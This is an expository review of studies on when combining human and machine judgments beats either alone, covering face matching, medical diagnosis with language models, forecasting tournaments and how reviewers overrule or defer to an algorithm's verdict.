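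The researchers compared several models of what two people can communicate to each other. If they share only their confidence, the pair's sensitivity should be (s1 + s2)/√2, where s1 and s2 are the members' sensitivities. This is the result of equal averaging when r = 0. Confidence reflects how strong the evidence seems relative to one's own noise, so a poor observer can sound as sure as a good one and gets the same weight. If people could also share how reliable their perception is, the pair would reach √(s1² + s2²), the result of ideal weighting when r = 0, and a weak partner would never make the pair less sensitive than its better member.

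Pairs with similar sensitivity beat their better member. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display in some trials. Most pairs in which one member had less than about 40% of the other's sensitivity then did worse than their better member. Of the two accounts, only the confidence account predicts this. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, a later study of pairs who communicated by touch, found that the 14 pairs above that 40% level outperformed their better member and the 5 pairs below it did worse.

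Two further experiments by Bahrami and colleagues tested what the gain depends on. The gain disappeared when partners could see each other's answers but not discuss them, even though they learned after each trial who had been right. Partners who could talk still gained, even when they never learned the correct answer. Knowing who was generally better therefore did not make up for not knowing how sure each person was about the particular case.

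Pairs don't need to talk to gain this advantage, however. Koriat (2012) had people answer alone and state their confidence, then paired them up afterwards and took the more confident answer on each trial. This form of routing, based on confidence, reproduced the advantage of two people over one.

The method has a serious weakness. *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (Koriat, 2015) reports that confidence follows what most people would answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The more confident answer was more accurate than the better member's on questions that most people get right, but less accurate on questions that most people get wrong. In the model's terms, a question that misleads nearly everyone produces noise that all judges share, and their confidence doesn't reveal it. People don't seem to correct for this. *How trait confidence and communication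 shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that pairs keep relying on confidence even where it misleads them.

### People and machines share fewer errors

Adding a machine's judgment to a person's could help more than adding a second person's, if the machine makes different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 1,200 photographs of animals and everyday objects, each at four levels of distortion. They had 145 people sort images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images.

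The noise in a person's judgments correlated with the noise in a network's at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. On some distorted images, nearly all the networks were wrong while all six human viewers were right and confident, and on others the reverse was true.

Steyvers and colleagues compare a mixed pair of one person and one network with a pair of people and a pair of networks, rather than with the better single source. The mixed pair shows complementarity if it beats both. Their formula for the ideal combination, the same as the one above, implies that a mixed pair can win only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy. The range is limited even when r = 0 between the person and the network.

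Their baseline is useful for oversight because the alternative to a human reviewer is often a second model. According to the formula, if a machine with d = 2 is joined by an equally good second machine, with r = 0.7 between the two, the AUC rises from 0.921 to 0.937. To achieve the same with r = 0.4 and ideal weights, a person needs a sensitivity of about 1.57, or an AUC of 0.867. The person from the worked example, whose sensitivity is 1.2, would raise the AUC only to 0.926, which is less than a second machine would add. These correlations come from distorted photographs and older networks, so the exact threshold will differ elsewhere.

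The study also found that including confidence ratings made the combined judgments more accurate. On the most distorted images, combining only the answers of a person and a network gave an accuracy of 63.6%. Adding the person's three-level confidence rating raised it to 68.6%, and adding the network's scores raised it further to 72.2%. On the least distorted images, human confidence added less than one point because there were fewer errors to correct.

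### Combining judgments without knowing the correlation

Setting ideal weights requires knowing r, and people who receive machine advice usually don't know it. Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating the AI's answer as independent evidence when the person and the AI have partly looked at the same facts. A doctor who reads an X-ray, then sees an AI's reading of the same X-ray and feels doubly sure, has counted one piece of evidence twice. In the worked example, the row with weights that assume r = 0 shows the effect of this error. When r is actually 0.5, those weights lower the AUC to 0.915, below the machine's own 0.921.

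In their model, overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is less than half, the AI's help always improves the person's decisions, despite the double counting. If it is more than half, a weak AI makes those decisions worse, and only a strong enough one improves them. But as the AI gets stronger still, it eventually does better alone than the person does with its help.

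The person with AI help beats both the person alone and the AI alone only in the range between these two points, which can be very small. Suppose the person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, and two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. Under Amin and colleagues' formulas, the person with AI help then beats both only when the AI's evidence is between 0.67 and 1.11 times as strong as the person's. If the overlap is above three quarters, the range disappears.

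None of this would happen to a person who weighed the evidence perfectly. Extra information would never harm that person's judgment, and the human contribution would keep some value however strong the AI became, as long as it included something new. The paper's conclusion that automation eventually wins therefore depends on people never learning to discount shared evidence. It also assumes that overlap stays about the same across generations of AI, because newer systems draw more evidence from the same pool, though the paper notes that new sensors or data sources would change that.

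Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how good the AI is. Their baseline is the person alone, so they ask about augmentation. They look for a way of using the AI's forecasts that is guaranteed not to make the person's forecasts worse, for every quality of AI the person considers possible. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a method exists as long as the AI's forecasts bear at least some minimum relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires

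shared error < minimum relation between AI and truth × share of noise in the human forecast

where "shared error" is the largest covariance between the two errors that the person considers possible. A precise forecaster has little noise, which makes the right-hand side small. Good forecasters can therefore rarely be sure that an unfamiliar AI will help them, even when it would.

Real forecasts mostly make this condition hard to meet. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 correlated at 0.96. Part of this correlation arises because the questions resolve as yes or no, so two forecasters who both say 60% miss by the same amount whatever happens, and neither could have avoided the error. For predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was only 0.22.

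The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the model err differently from people, for instance by asking for contrarian reasoning. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, falling to −0.34 with the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments. That prompt made the model's own forecasts less accurate but slightly improved the combined forecasts. Their squared error was 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 under the ordinary prompt and 0.0052 for the human forecasts alone. The gain is tiny, but it shows that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the one that most improves the combined forecasts.

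### When the person settles the disagreement

In many workplaces, nobody computes weights, and a person decides after seeing both judgments. Campagner and colleagues work out when these decisions beat both sources, without assuming anything about noise or confidence. If the person never departs from an answer on which both agree, two conditions are necessary and sufficient. The person must be right more often than not when overruling the machine, and the machine must be right more often than not when the person gives way to it.

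All seven medical studies met the second condition, but only three met the first, and only those three showed complementarity. The endoscopists were right in 954 of the 1,205 cases in which they overruled the AI, and their final accuracy was 80.2%, about 3 points above their unaided accuracy. They achieved about a third of the gain an oracle would have added. In a study of knee scans, 12 radiologists were right in only 202 of the 440 cases in which they overruled the AI. The opportunity was also about 14%, but their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. Five of the seven studies, including the one with knee scans, used a simulated AI, whose pattern of errors may not be typical of real systems.

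In all three successful studies the doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the four failures the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts point to another explanation, because doctors in the four failures kept their first answer, rather than deferring to the AI, in 68% to 87% of disagreements. The radiologists kept theirs in 87%, but the AI was right in 56% of their disagreements and they showed almost no ability to tell which ones. When they overruled the AI, they were right 46% of the time, compared with the 44% they would have achieved by choosing cases at random.

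## How much less accurate than the machine a person can be and still help

Averaging avoids the problem the radiologists had, because nobody has to decide which disagreements to trust. An organisation only has to decide whose ratings to include. For this decision, Phillips and colleagues propose the proximal accuracy rule, which recommends averaging two judges' ratings when the judges are about equally accurate and otherwise using only the more accurate judge's ratings. Earlier research had found that the rule holds for pairs of people, but nobody had checked whether it holds for a person and a machine.

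### The rule on two face tests

Phillips and colleagues reanalysed two existing tests. In the first, 27 forensic facial examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a professional meeting on face identification but had no training in it rated 84 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. These 73 participants had up to 30 seconds for each pair, and the machine was the 2015 Oxford network. The second was the 2018 test, with its 20 pairs, all 184 participants and the best of its four algorithms.

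The Oxford network reached an AUC of 0.947 on the 84 pairs but only 0.68 on the 20 pairs of the 2018 test. The gap in accuracy between a person and a machine therefore depends partly on the images they judge.

For each participant, the researchers averaged the machine's rescaled scores with the person's ratings and computed the fusion benefit, the gain in AUC over the better judge. The benefit shrank as the accuracy gap grew, with a correlation of −0.90 on the 84 pairs and −0.85 on the 20 pairs, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. When two people's ratings were averaged instead, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.70.

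The researchers then turned the pattern into a rule for deciding whose ratings to use:

if |machine's AUC − person's AUC| ≤ threshold, average the two; otherwise, take the machine's answer

They tried a range of thresholds for how far a person's AUC could fall below the machine's, and kept the one that gave the highest average AUC across all participants. On the 84 pairs the threshold was 0.092, so combining the machine's judgments with those of a person who scored 0.855 could still improve on the machine's 0.947. On the 20 pairs it was 0.188, so a person who scored 0.770 could still help a machine that scored 0.958.

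The rule requires a person's accuracy to be close to the machine's, but on these two tests it effectively sets only a minimum, because nobody could be good enough to be excluded. AUC cannot exceed 1.0, so a person could beat the machine by at most 0.053 on one test and 0.042 on the other, and both margins are within the rule's thresholds.

The table compares the average AUC under different arrangements.

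| | 84 pairs, 73 people | 20 pairs, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Random pairs of people | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Best possible pairs of people | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Individuals alone averaged 0.796 on the 20 pairs. On the 84 pairs, most people scored below the machine.

Averaging each participant's judgments with the machine's raised average accuracy on the 84 pairs, but 18 of the 73 combinations were less accurate than the machine alone, and the worst scored 0.874. On the 20 pairs, average accuracy was lower than the machine's own. The median combination there still scored 0.969, so at least half the combinations beat the machine, but some very weak raters lowered the average by more than the others raised it.

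Selective fusion removes that damage because it uses the machine's answer alone when the rater is weak. Its lowest score on the 84 pairs was therefore 0.947, the same as the machine's own. In forensic work, that minimum matters more than the small rise in the average, because a defendant's case goes to one examiner rather than to an average of 73.

The best possible pairs of people scored high, but choosing them required knowing every possible pair's fused score on the same test, which no laboratory knows in advance. A laboratory that knows nothing about individual accuracy should instead compare random pairs of people with each person's judgments averaged with the machine's. Averaging with the machine worked better on both tests.

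### How far to trust the thresholds

Phillips and colleagues chose the threshold for selective fusion that scored best on their data, then reported its score on the same data. Because the threshold can be set wide enough to fuse everyone or narrow enough to always take the machine's answer, selective fusion was bound to do at least as well on average as either approach. Their finding that it beats the alternatives therefore follows partly from how they chose the threshold, and the reported advantage is probably too large.

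The thresholds also differ by a factor of two. A laboratory that applied 0.092 to the 20-pair test would have turned away everyone who scored between 0.770 and 0.866, although they helped on average. Applying 0.188 to the 84 pairs would have let in people who did harm on average.

The rule also used each person's score on the same images whose ratings it then combined. In practice, an organisation has to estimate a reviewer's accuracy from earlier cases, and a short test gives a poor estimate. By a standard approximation, someone with a true AUC of 0.80 would score within about 0.10 of it on only two thirds of tests like the 20-pair one. With 84 pairs, someone with a true AUC of 0.855 would score within about 0.04 of it equally often. Each margin is roughly half the threshold that the score would be used to apply. Using the same images for both steps also makes the rule look better than it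 is, because people who were lucky on those images count as accurate and their lucky ratings then improve the average.

The strong correlations between gap and benefit also need careful interpretation. Most participants scored below the machine, whose AUC is the same for everyone. For them, the reported correlation is just the correlation between a person's own AUC and the fused AUC, with the sign reversed. We would expect more accurate people to produce more accurate averages, because their ratings make up half of each average. These data can't distinguish the claim that similarly accurate judges combine well from the simpler claim that accurate judges do.

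Pairs of people could separate the two, but the better person's score is added when computing the gap and subtracted when computing the benefit. Suppose two equally able people would each normally score 0.85, and their averaged judgments score 0.89. If both score 0.85, the gap is zero and the benefit is 0.04. If luck gives one of them 0.90 and the other 0.80, the gap is 0.10 and the benefit is −0.01. Luck alone can therefore produce some of the negative correlation between gap and benefit.

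Equal weighting makes weak partners look more harmful than they need to be. In the signal model, the thresholds correspond to a person with 65% of the machine's sensitivity on the 84 pairs and 43% on the 20 pairs. If the judges' noise is independent, the model predicts that equal averaging helps once the person has more than 41% of the machine's sensitivity. A threshold of 65% corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.37. Perhaps people share fewer errors with the 2017 algorithm than with the 2015 one, but 20 pairs are too few to establish that. The rescaling also gave the two judges' ratings the same range, whereas the model assumes they have the same noise.

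The median student in the 2018 test had an AUC of 0.68. If this student's noise were independent of the machine's, averaging the two equally would lower the AUC from the machine's 0.958 to 0.940, but giving the student about a fifth of the weight would raise it to 0.963. If the noise had a correlation of 0.27, the student's ideal weight would be zero. The thresholds therefore mark where equal averaging starts to do harm, and a person well below them can sometimes still help if given less weight.

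Finally, both machines were already so accurate that a bad partner could lower the AUC by much more than a good one could raise it. The largest possible improvement was 0.053 on the 84 pairs and 0.042 on the 20 pairs, and selective fusion achieved about 40% of each. On the 20 pairs, that gain equals fewer than two of the 96 comparisons used to calculate the AUC.

A fixed limit on the AUC gap between person and machine also becomes too lenient as machines improve. If the person still needs at least 65% of the machine's sensitivity, they need an AUC of at least 0.936 when the machine's is 0.99. Someone at 0.90 would be within the 0.092 limit but would still make the result worse.

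It may still be wise to screen out the weakest reviewers. The comparison between fusing everyone and using the machine alone involves no threshold, and it gave opposite results on the 84 pairs and the 20 pairs, which had many more weak raters. An organisation that wants to average should set its own pass mark on one set of cases and check it on another. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed the machine.

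### Doctors pooled with doctors and with language models

Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors to study when a group beats its best member. They combined independent diagnoses by taking either the majority verdict or the most confident doctor's. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the group could beat its best member only if the doctors were similarly accurate, and it did worse than that member if their accuracy differed too much. This was true for groups of different sizes and for stronger and weaker best members.

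Arithmetic shows why a majority vote follows this pattern. Suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time, two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, and all three err independently. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, because the colleagues often outvote the best doctor. If the colleagues are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time. For the vote to match the best doctor, the colleagues must each be right 75% of the time, and more often if they tend to make the same mistakes.

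Neither of the medical study's methods averages judgments, so the importance of similar accuracy can't be just a side effect of rescaling scores or of using AUC. But all the judges were human, so the study doesn't directly test combining a person with a machine.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and language models. It used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform, for which physicians had given 40,762 diagnoses, each either a single disease or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. Software then matched different names for the same disease.

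To pool the lists, the researchers scored each disease by its rank and the weight of whoever had named it. A first place counted for the full weight, a second place for half and a third place for a third. Suppose a model with a weight of 0.6 lists pneumonia first and pulmonary embolism second, while a physician with a weight of 0.4 names only pulmonary embolism. Pneumonia gets 0.6 and pulmonary embolism gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the pooled diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

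The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the rest. This avoids the main weakness of the face thresholds. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, since many had diagnosed only a few cases. The method therefore didn't require an estimate of any particular physician's accuracy.

Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding one physician's diagnosis still improved every model's results, and one physician with one model did better than either alone. The best model improved the least. Physicians gained more from adding either of the two best models than from adding another physician.

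The correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. If an answer counts as right whenever the correct disease is anywhere on the list, these percentages imply an opportunity of about 10% and a risk of about 25% for the model that missed the fewest diagnoses. This measure put physicians at a disadvantage because they could stop after one diagnosis, while the models always had to give five.

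Open-ended questions make it easier to find the correct answer when judgments differ. The terminology used to match diagnoses contains more than 83,000 disorders, so a physician will rarely name the right one by luck, whereas a coin flip answers a yes/no question correctly half the time. Wrong answers also tend to differ from one another. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same diagnosis, though two models did so more often. Agreement between a physician and a model is therefore good evidence that they are right. Reviewers who can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" don't have this advantage, because any two who are wrong about a case must give the same answer.

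Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over the routine ones doctors mostly see. The models are also several generations old. A current model would probably miss fewer diagnoses, leaving less for a physician to add, though the study can't show how much less.

### Forecasters and bots

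Forecasting now appears to meet the rule's main condition. The platform Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar convergence between AI models and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events.

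These figures compare teams, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer. Part of the bots' standing comes from pooling their forecasts. On yes/no questions, Metaculus does this by taking the median. In spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2.

Adding weaker bots then made the team less accurate. In the spring, accuracy started to fall once the team had more than ten members, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Taking the median limits the effect of a few wild forecasts, but not of poor forecasts from most of the team. The result fits the proximal accuracy rule, although every team member was a machine.

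The spring analysis compares professionals with bots but doesn't pool them, so the near tie shows only that averaging the two is worth trying. Where the gap is wide, pooling has a poor record. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and language models predict which of 30 Kickstarter ventures would raise more money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs of ventures in the right order, and the best human roughly 60%. No combination of people and models beat Gemini alone. That comparison is a little unfair to pooling, because the researchers identified Gemini as the best of many models only after the results were in. Someone choosing a model beforehand might have picked a worse one and gained more from pooling.

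Similar accuracy isn't enough either if the forecasters make the same errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one who duplicates what the group already knows. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also treats accuracy and low correlation as separate qualities to trade off when choosing models for a pool. For example, the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included the model Grok partly because its errors correlated less with those of the other models.

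Byun and Wilder found a discouragingly high correlation of 0.96 between people and machines on ForecastBench. After they recalibrated the human forecasts to fit the outcomes, the squared error was 0.154, and adding GPT-5's forecasts left it at 0.154. Asking GPT-5 for contrarian reasoning cut the correlation to 0.50 but reduced the combined error only to 0.153.

This result doesn't prove that pooling is useless. Because their method uses the AI only where an improvement is guaranteed, it can miss gains that ordinary averaging would capture. The uncalibrated forecasts also had strangely large squared errors, 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, when always answering 50% on yes/no questions would give 0.25. A large bias common to both sets of forecasts, or a problem in the data, could account for much of the correlation. Metaculus could run a cleaner test by averaging the professionals' median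 forecast with the bot team's on the 99 questions that both answered in the spring, then comparing the average's accuracy with that of the better team.

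## What happens when people see the machine's answer before deciding

In many jobs the machine answers first. At an automated passport gate, software compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, and an officer at a screen sees the result and can overrule it. The officer's answer is then no longer independent of the machine's, although fusion requires independence. The officer, rather than an averaging formula, also decides how much weight to give the machine's answer in each case.

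For yes/no questions, the accuracy of this arrangement depends on two counts, each taken as a share of all cases:

accuracy with review = machine's accuracy + machine errors corrected − correct machine answers overruled

To beat the machine, a reviewer has to make more corrections than mistaken overrides, as Campagner and colleagues found in medical studies. This is difficult when the machine is accurate, because there are few errors to correct. If the machine gets 82 of 84 face pairs right, a reviewer who catches both errors can overrule one correct answer and still beat it, but a second mistaken override would only tie the machine. A reviewer who catches only one of the errors has to avoid mistaken overrides entirely to beat the machine.

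### How far a label moves people

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) had 30 students judge whether the two photographs in each of 210 pairs showed the same person, as 195 pairs did. Each pair carried a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and unresolved on the rest. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and asked them to ignore every label.

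The students were less accurate when the label was wrong than when it was correct. On pairs that showed one person, they were right 81% of the time with a correct label, 76% with "unresolved" and 72% with a wrong label. On pairs that showed two people, the figures were 69%, 63% and 61%. Each student saw only three two-person pairs with a wrong label. Only the difference between correct and wrong labels was statistically significant. In two further experiments, wrong labels again lowered accuracy, even when the students' task was to check the labels.

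A larger experiment helps to explain what the labels do. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces and a seven-point scale. They dropped 33 people who misjudged easy pairs of celebrities. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels supposedly from a computer, and a third saw labels supposedly from a person. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of the people who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

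People mistook 25% of different-person pairs for matches when the label said "same", 17% when it said "different", and 19% when there was no label. Correct matches also rose to 72% with a "same" label and fell to 66% with a "different" label. The area under the curve changed by less than 0.02, so people could tell the two kinds of pair apart about as well with labels as without them. The labels only changed how readily they said "same". Howard and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that labels distract people from the faces.

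Labels moved volunteers' answers equally whether they were told the labels came from other people or from a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%).

The shift was also small. Changing a label from "different" to "same" raised the average rating by 0.39 points. If people had taken a weighted average of their own rating and a label worth +3 or −3, a shift of that size would mean they gave the label between 6% and 7% of the weight. The equal averaging used in the 2018 fusion results gives the machine 50%.

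People rely on the label more when the faces are harder to see. In Barragan, Howard and colleagues' *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), 150 people took a similar test, some of them with a digital face mask covering half of one photograph. Without masks, the false match rate was 21% with a "same" label and 16% with a "different" label. With masks, the rates were 33% and 13%. Masks also lowered accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people's ratings were just as confident. In a second study, with 497 people, masks increased the label's influence less when the researchers made people aware that the algorithm could be wrong.

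All three teams invented their machine's answers and assigned the errors without regard to the faces. This makes a reviewer's job easier than with a real algorithm, which errs on lookalikes and bad photographs. In Fysh and Bindemann's test, the labels that gave a verdict were right 75% of the time. The students' averages imply that the students were right on about 78% of those pairs and about 75% of the unresolved ones. The combination would then have done slightly better than either alone, even though the students were trying to ignore the machine. This probably depended on the labels being wrong about many easy faces.

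### Help from a machine that is more accurate than the person

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, placed the machine's errors more realistically. They ran a real algorithm on 168 pairs of faces, and it got every pair right. They then reversed its answer on the pairs closest to its borderline. Participants judged half of the pairs alone and the other half with the machine's answer on the screen. In the first experiment, they knew that the machine was right on 97.6% of pairs and were told to correct it when it was wrong. A control group that never got help did not improve in the second half.

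Two later studies used the same kind of simulated machine. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 people on an easier set of photographs. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people each pair for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the machine's verdict and gave a final answer. The table shows average accuracy, and the last column gives the share of the gap between person and machine that closed after people saw the verdict.

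| Experiment | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with help | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict only | 75.5% | 97.6% | 83.5% | 36% |
| Same, with a similarity score | 76.2% | 97.6% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Same, weaker machine, accuracy stated | 76.6% | 92.9% | 84.0% | 45% |
| Same, weaker machine, accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 92.9% | 81.2% | 37% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 82.2% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 71% |
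| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 92.3% | 78.9% | 50% |

In all six rows, the machine's help made people more accurate, but the average person with help was still less accurate than the machine. This is augmentation without complementarity, and the organisation would have done better to use the machine alone.

People lost most of this accuracy by overruling the machine when it was right. In the first row, the average participant got about 14 of 84 pairs wrong with the machine's help. The machine got only two wrong, so in at least 12 of those 14 cases the participant rejected a correct answer, despite knowing the machine's accuracy. People also relied on the machine too much, since their accuracy on the pairs it got wrong fell when they saw its answer. But the machine made so few errors that this could lower their overall accuracy only slightly.

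The signal model from earlier suggests how inefficient this is. Participants in the first experiment had a sensitivity of 1.67 alone and 2.34 with help, and the machine had 3.96. An equal average of the machine's judgments and the participants' unaided ones would have a sensitivity of 3.98 if their noise were independent, and 2.82 if it were identical, which is the worst case for averaging. The comparison is rough, because the researchers invented the machine's errors and participants saw its verdict without a rating. But a reanalysis of the same data, *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* by Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, also suggests inefficiency. It compared the participants with statistical models of collaboration, and the least efficient models were among those that fitted.

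More information about the machine didn't clearly help. People who saw a similarity score next to the verdict had a higher average, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. It also didn't matter whether people knew the machine's exact accuracy or had heard only that it was right on "most" pairs.

Participants did notice when a machine was bad. When Carragher and Hancock gave some of them a machine that was right on only 54.8% of face pairs, their accuracy stayed at about 75%, even when nobody had told them how poor the machine was. Perhaps they saw it fail on faces they found easy and stopped following its answers.

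People find it harder to spot a good machine's occasional errors. In the last of the five experiments, one machine erred only on the easiest pairs, which more than 89% of people judge correctly without help. Another erred only on the hardest pairs. Both machines were right 90.5% of the time. People did no better with the first machine than with the second, although the researchers had expected them to correct the first machine's easy errors and beat it. People often accepted those errors and overruled many correct answers.

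### Which answers people overrule

The study of time pressure is the most informative about individual decisions because it recorded each person's answer before they saw the machine's. People changed their minds mainly when they had been unsure. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the machine's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of the pairs it got wrong. When they had called their first answer definite, they switched on 6.7% of each.

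So people decided whether to switch based on their own confidence, which was a poor guide to whether the machine was right. By a rough estimate from the paper's counts, the machine was right in about nine out of ten disagreements, and people who held out against it were right only about 12% of the time. They would have been right 10% of the time if they had chosen at random when to hold out. The radiologists who reviewed knee scans with AI help were just as bad at choosing when to hold out, but the machine they used was much weaker.

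Time pressure made people rely on the machine more. They changed their verdict on 17.7% of pairs when they had two seconds to look and on 14.8% when they had ten. This was reasonable, because their first answers were worse after the shorter look, and final accuracy was nearly the same, at 77.6% with two seconds and 79.8% with ten. When the machine was wrong, seeing its verdict cut people's accuracy by 44% of its starting level at two seconds and by 31% at ten. Hua and colleagues couldn't confirm that this difference was real, because each person saw only two machine errors at each speed.

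In the 2024 study, people who trusted the machine gained more from its help but corrected fewer of its errors. Before getting any help, 130 of the 160 participants said they trusted the machine to assist them and 30 said they didn't. The first group gained a median of 10 percentage points from the help and the second 6.25. Each person saw the machine make two errors. Those who trusted it corrected 1.06 of them on average and the others 1.33, although the two groups had been equally good at such pairs when working alone. Trust helped overall because the machine gave 38 correct answers and only two wrong ones. It would help less if missing an error were much worse than rejecting a correct answer, as it might be at a border.

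Many participants seem to have expected to score lower with the machine's help than it would score alone. They had just heard that it was right 95% of the time, but predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the machine alone.

### The people who beat the machine

Thirty-seven participants scored higher than the machine, which missed two of the 40 pairs. Fifteen of them got every pair right and 22 missed one. Another 37 participants matched the machine's score. Eight of these accepted all of its answers, and another eight corrected both of its errors but rejected two of its correct answers.

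Carragher and colleagues suggest that people who do well with help tend to be good at matching faces and willing to trust automation. Those who equalled or beat the machine had averaged 85.7% alone, compared with 79.2% for everyone else. Employers might therefore look for these traits when hiring reviewers.

Some of the 37 people who beat the machine were probably just lucky. The average participant corrected about 1.1 of the machine's two errors and rejected about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. If all 160 participants had shared those tendencies, about 18 would have beaten the machine by chance. Twice as many did, so people do seem to differ in how well they use the machine's help, but a single test of 40 pairs can't show which of the 37 would succeed again. Doing well alone didn't guarantee beating the machine either. Three people had perfect scores when working alone, but with the machine's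 help they scored 92.5%, 95% and 97.5%, so only one of them beat the machine's 95%.

The test was also easier than the researchers had intended, and its machine was weaker than the best real ones. With a machine that made one error in 1,000 answers, even an excellent reviewer would have only one answer to correct and 999 correct answers they might wrongly change.

### Rare impostors and a machine without errors

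Nearly all of these tests used equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. In real passport checks, very few travellers use someone else's passport, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom encounter. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier face-matching experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly half of them when they made up a tenth of the pairs.

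Their own test had 160 pairs, of which 16 were mismatches, and the mix of ethnicities matched London's. They used a real algorithm and did not change its answers. The algorithm got every pair right, and they told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Participants rated each pair first without the algorithm's answer and then with it. In one experiment, 54 people saw the algorithm's similarity score, and in another, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch".

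The machine was always right, so anyone could have scored 100% by copying its answers, but nobody did. Every override was a mistake, which means the experiment couldn't have found complementarity. It does cleanly measure how often people reject good advice when no bad advice has given them reason for suspicion, and they did so frequently.

The two displays led to similar improvements in telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but people who saw only verdicts became more willing to answer "match" after seeing the machine give that answer nine times out of ten. This shift appeared even in the ratings they gave before seeing its answer. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount on every pair, however close the algorithm's score was to the borderline. People who saw the scores changed their ratings less when the score was near the borderline. Showing scores may therefore be worthwhile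 even if overall accuracy stays the same, since border officers most need to avoid wrongly accepting an impostor.

In this study, people's answers to ten questions about trust in AI were unrelated to how well they did with the algorithm's help. The 2024 study, which asked about trust in the particular machine being used, did find a relation.

### The average over 106 experiments

Face matching could be a special case, since people are worse at comparing strangers' faces than they tend to think. The broadest check is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations so that researchers can combine results from different scales. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and a g of 0.8 is large.

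On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, did better alone (g = −0.23). The face experiments follow this general pattern.

The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. In the two earlier examples, people were better than the AI at identifying birds and worse at spotting fake hotel reviews.

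The negative half of this split is easy to explain. If people with the final say move only part of the way from their own answers towards the machine's, they will end up between the two, as they did in every row of the table above. But the same habit would have put the people identifying birds somewhere between the AI's 73% and their own 81%. They reached 90% with its help, so they must have accepted the AI's answer mostly where it was right and kept their own elsewhere. People can apparently judge the machine's individual answers only when they are better at the task than it is.

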